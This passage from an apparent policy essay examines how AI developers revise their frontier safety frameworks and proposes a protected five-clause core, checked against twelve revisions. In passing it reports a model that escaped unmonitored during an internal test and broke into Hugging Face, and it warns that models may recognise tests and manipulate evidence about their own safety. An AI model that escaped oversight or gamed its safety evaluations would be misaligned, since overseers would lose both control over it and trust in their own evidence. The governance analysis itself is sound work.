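Under version 3.4, a model can also meet the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. Anthropic wrote in the log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company was still able to apply it in November, partly because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. Zinner reports that in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, the company declared the threshold met because of its expectations for future models. A rule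 that required an observed doubling would have delayed the planned safeguards until the acceleration had already happened.

### When a measure stops working

A test stops being informative once every new model passes it. This happened to Anthropic's quick biology tests, and the autonomy tasks of 2023 would probably be uninformative today too. A developer bound to a test like that would either treat every model as dangerous or look for a reason to ignore the result.

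AI models may also learn to recognise a test, and a test that cannot be changed could then keep giving misleadingly reassuring results. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will meet its recommended standard for sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". For systems that could take over much of AI research, it recommends that developers consider whether the systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety.

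Even a good measure can be too imprecise near the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be well below or well above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before several unreleased models were added, and outsiders normally cannot test such models.

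No numerical threshold should be made permanent while the people who know most about it can look at the same evidence and disagree over whether a company has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further in November and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

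### OpenAI's overdue revision

OpenAI revised its framework too little. When the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had first published the framework well before models approached their present abilities in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's main reason for the rewrite was that developing and testing a model had become risky before any release. At the High level, version 2 concentrates on safeguards before deployment, but the model that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. OpenAI also said it had monitored the activities it considered most dangerous, such as its largest training runs and internal use of its best models, but not every run in which a model could use tools. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist said nobody was monitoring the model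 that escaped because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now wants a framework that covers training and deployment together and accounts for the environments in which models work.

OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It could have adopted them without rewriting its framework, which did not forbid extra safeguards. Freezing version 2 as a minimum would therefore not have caused the failure, but it might have encouraged the same complacency. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework, in July. A company can keep its parameters open to revision without having anyone responsible for revising them.

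### How open parameters can undo a fixed commitment

When Anthropic introduced version 2, it wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The same revision changed the testing interval, the safety margin, the elicitation budget, the self-replication threshold and the lists of controls, all of which helped determine what that commitment required. An unamendable commitment to adequate safeguards would have allowed all of these changes.

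Each change had a reasonable explanation, so the danger of gradual loosening is hard to see from a single revision. If a developer reduces a margin by a tenth in each of six revisions, the margin ends at 53% of its original size, even if each reduction is too small for anyone to contest. Readers who compare each version only with the previous one will never see a large change, so a developer should also compare every loosened parameter with its first published value.

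Developers can also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may update the threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was set too low. But Google makes both the finding and the change, so a company following the same process could move a threshold just to keep working. A developer can also leave a parameter unchanged but interpret it narrowly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

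### Rules for revising parameters

A developer could publish the evidence for a change along with the new text. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does something similar for safety goals. It keeps the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so a reader can see the promise and the evidence together. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reported in October that an automated system had achieved this ahead of the January 2027 target, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

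The most useful evidence for a change to a threshold would be a back-test, in which the developer applies the old and new wordings to its last few models and publishes both results. If Anthropic had done this in July 2026, outsiders would know whether the revised wording changed the verdict on the models it had a week later. The weakness of this approach is that some of the evidence may be confidential. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help others go faster. An outside reviewer could examine the full evidence and publish a judgement on whether it supports the revision, though the public would have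 to trust the reviewer.

Another rule would forbid a developer to loosen a parameter while a model is near the relevant threshold, when the developer is most tempted to do so. Taken literally, this could become a permanent ban. Anthropic has had trouble since late 2025 ruling out that its models have reached its AI research threshold, so the rule might have blocked any loosening, however honest, in all three of the threshold's 2026 revisions. A milder version would let the developer change the text at any time but judge existing models, and models already in training, by the old wording. Anthropic's narrower insider rule of May 2025 would then have applied only to models that came after Claude Opus 4. This version delays an honest correction by about one generation of models, which is a serious problem if the old wording is badly wrong. A developer could also evade it by calling an existing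 model new, much as critics accused Google of treating Deep Think as an existing model.

A framework could let a developer tighten a parameter immediately but require notice and an outside body's consent to loosen it. The closest provision in a current framework is Anthropic's statement that it will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. That is a useful test of motive, but it is only an aspiration, and a company that misses a goal can usually find another reason to lower it.

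An absolute ban on loosening would leave the rules too strict over time. Suppose that each year new evidence makes the right level of a parameter one step stricter or one step looser, with equal probability. If the developer can only tighten the rule, then after three years it will be one step too strict on average, and it will match the evidence in only three cases out of eight. Allowing the developer to loosen the rule with consent corrects this if the approver is competent. Some changes, such as Anthropic's move to less frequent but better tests, have no clear direction.

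A developer that expects a rule to be hard to loosen may also start with a weak one. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommends. He says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A rule against shortening the period would be much easier to accept at 14 days than at 60. The approver could let the developer try a stricter value for a year and then return to the old one without needing consent.

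Expiry dates would deal with neglect, which the other rules do not. Each parameter would lapse after a fixed time unless the developer gave reasons for renewing it. Jefferson's nineteen years would be far too long, and a year may be about right. Google already reviews its framework at least once a year, but its parameters stay in force if the review changes nothing.

The developer must not benefit from letting a parameter lapse. If a threshold disappeared on its expiry date, a company could remove it by doing nothing. A stricter default should take over instead, such as treating every new frontier model as if it had crossed the threshold. The default would also apply if the approving body could not agree on a renewal, so a developer would have to seek renewal early enough to get a decision.

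Renewal can become a formality, especially if dozens of parameters expire in the same week, and a firm deadline may produce a rushed rewrite. A one-year limit on version 2 of OpenAI's framework would have forced a review by April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach. The reviewers might have noticed that the company did not monitor all of its training runs. But they would have worked for a company that was then underestimating its models, and could easily have renewed the old rules.

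## Drafting the protected core and checking it against past revisions

Notice, consent and expiry dates can protect a framework's parameters while the developer keeps revising them, but the commitments behind the parameters need wording that can stay fixed. The sample core below has one clause for each of the four commitments, in the form that held up best, and a fifth that protects them all. No developer or scholar appears to have proposed such a text. This draft is an illustration, and a company's lawyers would certainly want to change it.

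### A sample core

> 1. If a model has reached a capability threshold in this framework, or the developer cannot show that it has not, the developer will not train it further, use it internally or release it unless the developer has put safeguards in place and described them well enough for an outsider to review.
>
> 2. For each such model, the developer will decide whether to pause or continue. Within 30 days, and before any release, it will publish the decision, its reasons, any safeguard this framework calls for that the model still lacks, and any conduct by rivals that it relied on in deciding.
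>
> 3. The developer will publish every change to this framework, to any document that defines its terms or takes over its commitments, and to any interpretation it relies on, at least seven days before the change takes effect. It will publish the old and new texts, a marked comparison, and the reason for each change in meaning, starting with weakenings.
>
> 4. A change that lets the developer do something this framework forbids, or skip something it requires, takes effect only if an approving body consents. The body's members have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer's management cannot appoint or remove them. The body decides which changes this clause covers and publishes its votes and reasons. It may hand its role to another body that meets the same conditions.
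>
> 5. No procedure may remove clauses 1 to 5 or make them require less than this text does. They override the rest of this framework and apply to any document that replaces it or takes over its commitments. The approving body settles any doubt about their meaning. They lapse only if the developer stops developing AI models.

In clause 1, "cannot show" puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's November proposal for the whole industry would similarly require developers to demonstrate first that they can monitor the system well enough, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI also concedes that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so clause 1 does not name any particular safeguard.

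A developer with a weak filter and a plan for a better one can satisfy clause 1 by describing the weak filter, but clause 2 requires it to say that the filter falls short of what the framework calls for. The 30-day limit comes from Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed.

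Clause 4 defines a weakening by its effect because developers tend to describe their revisions favourably. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as having "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its critical levels in version 3.0. Both descriptions are partly fair, but both revisions also loosened something.

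Clause 5 sets the original text as the minimum, so a developer can undo later tightening. If the clause forbade all loosening, a developer that extended the notice period in clause 3 from a week to a month could never go back, and would probably not try the longer period. Clause 5 also gives the approving body final authority over what the text means, since a company has no court to interpret it. This raises Schwartzberg's objection that entrenchment moves change from amendment to interpretation, but here the interpreter is outside management and clause 3 requires the developer to publish any new interpretation it relies on.

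The developer could delete every threshold, leaving clause 1 with nothing to apply to, unless the approving body refused under clause 4.

### Twelve revisions

The core can be tested by assuming that each framework had contained it from the first version, alongside the text the company actually wrote. A revision counts as blocked if any part of it contradicts the core, as slowed if any part needs the approving body's consent, and as let through if the developer only has to publish it a week early. Anthropic made eight of the twelve revisions on record, Google three, and OpenAI one. Google's three are the changes between the four versions listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*.

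| Revision | Effect of the core | Change that triggers it | Welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Slowed | Wider exception for rivals; looser parameters | Disputed |
| Anthropic 2.1 | Slowed | Promise to define ASL-4 tests dropped | Yes |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Slowed | Less protection against insiders | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Blocked in part | Most work no longer conditional on safeguards | Disputed |
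| Anthropic 3.1 | Slowed | Choice between two readings of the AI research threshold | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Let through | None; the Trust gained powers | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.3 | Slowed | New wording for novel weapons | Probably not |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Slowed | Fewer staff see unredacted reports | Yes |
| OpenAI 2 | Slowed | Persuasion dropped, among other changes | Yes |
| Google 2.0 | Blocked in part | A hold on development became optional | Yes |
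| Google 3.0 | Slowed | Narrower AI research threshold | Yes |
| Google 3.1 | Slowed | Fewer reassessments of updated models | Yes |

The core would have blocked part of two revisions, slowed nine and let one through. The result seems welcome in nine cases, disputed in two and probably unwelcome in one. The slowed revisions might also have failed, since the approving body could have refused consent.

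Three of the classifications could easily have gone the other way. Anthropic's version 3.1 counts as a weakening only if readers could fairly have taken the older wording to mean researchers' productivity. Version 3.3 both broadened and narrowed the threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.0, the threshold concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now includes damage comparable to COVID-19, so it covers more weapons. But a model previously had only to help a team significantly, and now it must stand in for a scarce specialist, so the threshold probably covers fewer models. An approving body might have spent weeks on this revision, although it looks like an honest correction. If the body had approved both revisions without delay, the core would have slowed seven revisions and let three through.

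Version 2.0 of Google's framework is the third doubtful case. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached its evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote only that its response plan "may involve" a hold. Clause 1 does not make a hold optional. Google could reply that version 1.0 already allowed an alternative to stopping, and on that reading the core would only have slowed the change.

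Version 3.0 has no sentence about a hold. The earlier sentence had already become optional, so deleting it arguably let Google do nothing new. Google narrowed its AI research threshold in similar steps. The first version covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The second covered one that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, for example twofold. The third covers a model only after it "has been" used this way, and gives no number. The approving body would have seen from a marked comparison that removing "can" weakened the threshold, but not from Google's summary.

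The core requires consent for each change rather than for a whole version. Anthropic could therefore have adopted the promise in version 3.4 to disclose redactions after a week's notice while the approving body considered the new limit on who sees unredacted reports. The body would also have considered a smaller change in that version, which lets a Risk Report's coverage of models and activities end up to 30 days before publication. Similarly, Google could have raised its security level in version 3.1 while it waited for consent to its change on reassessments. The reassessment change deserved some attention because it came two months after critics complained that Google had not reassessed Deep Think. In the same version, Google also replaced a promise to update its framework every year with a promise to review it.

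The week's notice would have achieved little by itself, and the consent requirement would have mattered more. If Anthropic had published its insider footnote on 14 May 2025, the footnote could have taken effect on 21 May, one day before the company released Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's revision shows why consent is useful even when the new framework is better overall. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better, but Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and noted that version 1 had defined a Critical level for models able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. An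 approving body could have accepted the rest of the revision and asked OpenAI to keep persuasion at least as a research subject.

The core would not have protected Anthropic's pause pledge. Clause 1 would have kept the rule that the company may not continue with a dangerous model unless it has described its safeguards, and clause 3 would have kept the rule that it must publish changes before they take effect. But Anthropic could have ended the pledge itself with only the consent of an independent body, which might well have agreed. People who think removing the pledge was a serious mistake will find the core too weak.

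These results are biased in the core's favor, because its wording already reflects the revisions in the table. They also show that the core depends heavily on the approving body. Anthropic alone would have needed the body's consent four times between February and July 2026. If the body had approved every request, the core would have made a difference in only two of the twelve cases.

### Replacing the whole document

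Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. A rewrite can leave out a protected clause without anyone formally proposing to repeal it. Courts and scholars have long argued over when amending a constitution amounts to replacing it.

Colombia's constitution of 1991 contains no unamendable clause and lets the Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural faults. In 2003 the court held that Congress may reform the constitution but may not replace it with another, and that exceeding this power counts as a procedural fault. Under this substitution doctrine, the court identifies an essential element of the constitution and asks whether the amendment replaces it with an opposing one. In 2005 the court accepted an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term. In 2010 it stopped a referendum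 on letting him run for a third, and he left office that year. The court found procedural irregularities and also held that so long a presidency would undermine the separation of powers, partly because one president would influence appointments to many of the bodies meant to check him.

The Colombian test works fairly well on safety frameworks. An essential element of Anthropic's version 2.2 was its commitment not to train or release a model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans for the company and recommendations for the industry. That looks like a substitution, while a longer testing interval does not. But someone has to decide what is essential, and critics of the Colombian court complain that it does this case by case, whereas a written core settles the question in advance.

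Richard Albert calls a change that alters a constitution's basic rights, structure or identity a "dismemberment", even if politicians follow the amendment procedure. He does not think such changes are always bad, and his examples include the amendments that ended slavery in the United States. He wants politicians to admit when they are making such a change and, by default, to use at least the procedure used to adopt the constitution.

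Albert's rule protects a company's core commitments only as strongly as the procedure used to adopt them. If a board adopts the core by a simple vote, a later board can dismember it the same way. If the board, an independent trust and the shareholders all vote to adopt the core, all three should have to vote to remove it. Clause 5 is stricter, since it allows no removal at all. But a board that controls the document can always publish a new one, so a developer might do better to make the core very hard to amend than to claim it is unamendable.

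Outsiders would quickly notice a replacement, because they could search the new document for the five clauses. They might find it harder to notice that an ordinary commitment was missing from the rewrite.

### Other ways round

A developer can move commitments to another document without amending its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep separate documents for legal requirements, and OpenAI's differs from its framework in ways that would matter if one replaced the other.

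OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the voluntary one, though it calls its approach exploratory. In these respects, moving a commitment to the legal document could strengthen it, and regulators could enforce it.

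The legal document's third tier for cyberattacks is nearly identical to the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but the promise attached to it is narrower. OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and continued development may be approved if the risk is acceptable. It does not promise to halt development until it has specified safeguards. If OpenAI replaced its Critical level with a reference to that tier, it would keep the definition but drop the commitment to halt. Clauses 3 and 5 cover this change because they apply to any document that takes over a commitment.

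Limits on amending a framework do not cover promises that were never in it. In November, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to release. It could drop this requirement without changing the framework. To notice, outsiders would have to compare its later conduct with an old post, so important new promises belong in the framework.

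A narrow reading, like OpenAI's in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, is harder to spot than a second document. Under the core, relying on an unpublished reading would breach clause 3, and a dispute about clause 1 would go to the approving body. But the developer would still decide which questions to raise and might not notice that its own reading was doubtful, so someone inside would probably have to report the problem.

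Emergencies give a developer a more respectable reason to depart from a rule. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend certain basic rights to restore public order. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, President Hindenburg used it to suspend freedom of speech and assembly, among other rights. The suspension required no amendment and lasted until the end of the Nazi regime. The nearest equivalents in safety frameworks are the exceptions for competition.

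The core has no emergency exception because a developer needs one less often than it might seem. It can always add safeguards immediately, and it can release a model quickly to help defend against an attack as long as it has safeguards, has described them and publishes its decision first. The difficult case is when a government needs a developer to relax an ordinary rule within hours. The approving body could consent that quickly, but clause 3 would still require a week's notice. A company that believed lives were at stake would probably break the clause and defend itself afterwards. The breach would be visible, with a date and a stated reason, whereas a company might for years invoke an exception written into the core. Critics would be right to worry if the company had not returned to the rule by its next Risk Report.

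Finally, a developer can ignore a clause without amending it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that version 2 of the framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI did not need to amend anything to do that. The public learned that Anthropic had missed several requirements of its first policy because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the results.

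Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These measures are probably the best protection against a developer quietly neglecting its commitments. But the review doesn't assess the quality of safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't have to tell the public about a breach, even a substantiated one that creates a material safety risk. A developer that adopted the core should publish the findings on clauses 1 to 5 in full.

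### Where to put the core

Each of these evasions is more serious if nobody has the legal right to object. That depends on where the developer puts the core.

| Place | Who could object to a breach | Who could remove the core |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Staff, journalists and the public, but usually not in court | The board |
| The corporate charter | Shareholders, including a trust with a special share | The board and shareholders, with the trust's consent if the charter requires it |
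| A contract | The other party | The parties together |
| A statute | A regulator or attorney general | The legislature |

The company's safety policy is the easiest place to put the protected core. A regulator might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, and investors might sue if the company had repeated the promise in a prospectus. Both would have to contend with the company's description of the policy as voluntary and subject to change.

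A corporate charter is stronger because shareholders can ask a court to enforce it. The charter could bar the company from adopting a safety framework that lacks the five clauses unless the holder of a special class of shares consents, such as Anthropic's Trust, which holds the Class T share. The technical text could stay out of the charter. This would give the Trust a veto but would not make the core unamendable, and it is doubtful whether a Delaware court would uphold a charter clause that nobody could ever repeal. The arrangement suits Anthropic better than Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, would have to put rules for one part of its business into the charter of the whole group.

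A contract could work for any of the three developers. The other party might be a nonprofit set up for this purpose, which could ask a court to order compliance. The contract should explicitly allow such orders, because the nonprofit would struggle to prove that a missing safeguard had cost it money. The parties can always agree to amend or end the contract, so a counterparty that depends on the developer for funding or business would offer little protection. Several counterparties with different interests would be better. Rival developers would have good reason to monitor each other, but an agreement between them to restrict their work might raise antitrust problems.

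A statute gives a public authority the right to object, and it could apply the core to every developer, which would remove much of the competitive pressure to weaken the core. California's law already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a legislature could require those frameworks to include the core clauses. But a later legislature could repeal that requirement by an ordinary majority, and a company's promises in separate voluntary documents would remain outside the law unless the statute covered them too.

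A developer acting alone should therefore put the clauses in its policy and the right to refuse their removal in its charter, or in a contract if its corporate structure makes that impractical. It could do so without waiting for legislation. Clause 5 would not conflict with stronger minimum rules if legislators later adopted them, because it sets only a minimum for what the developer must promise.
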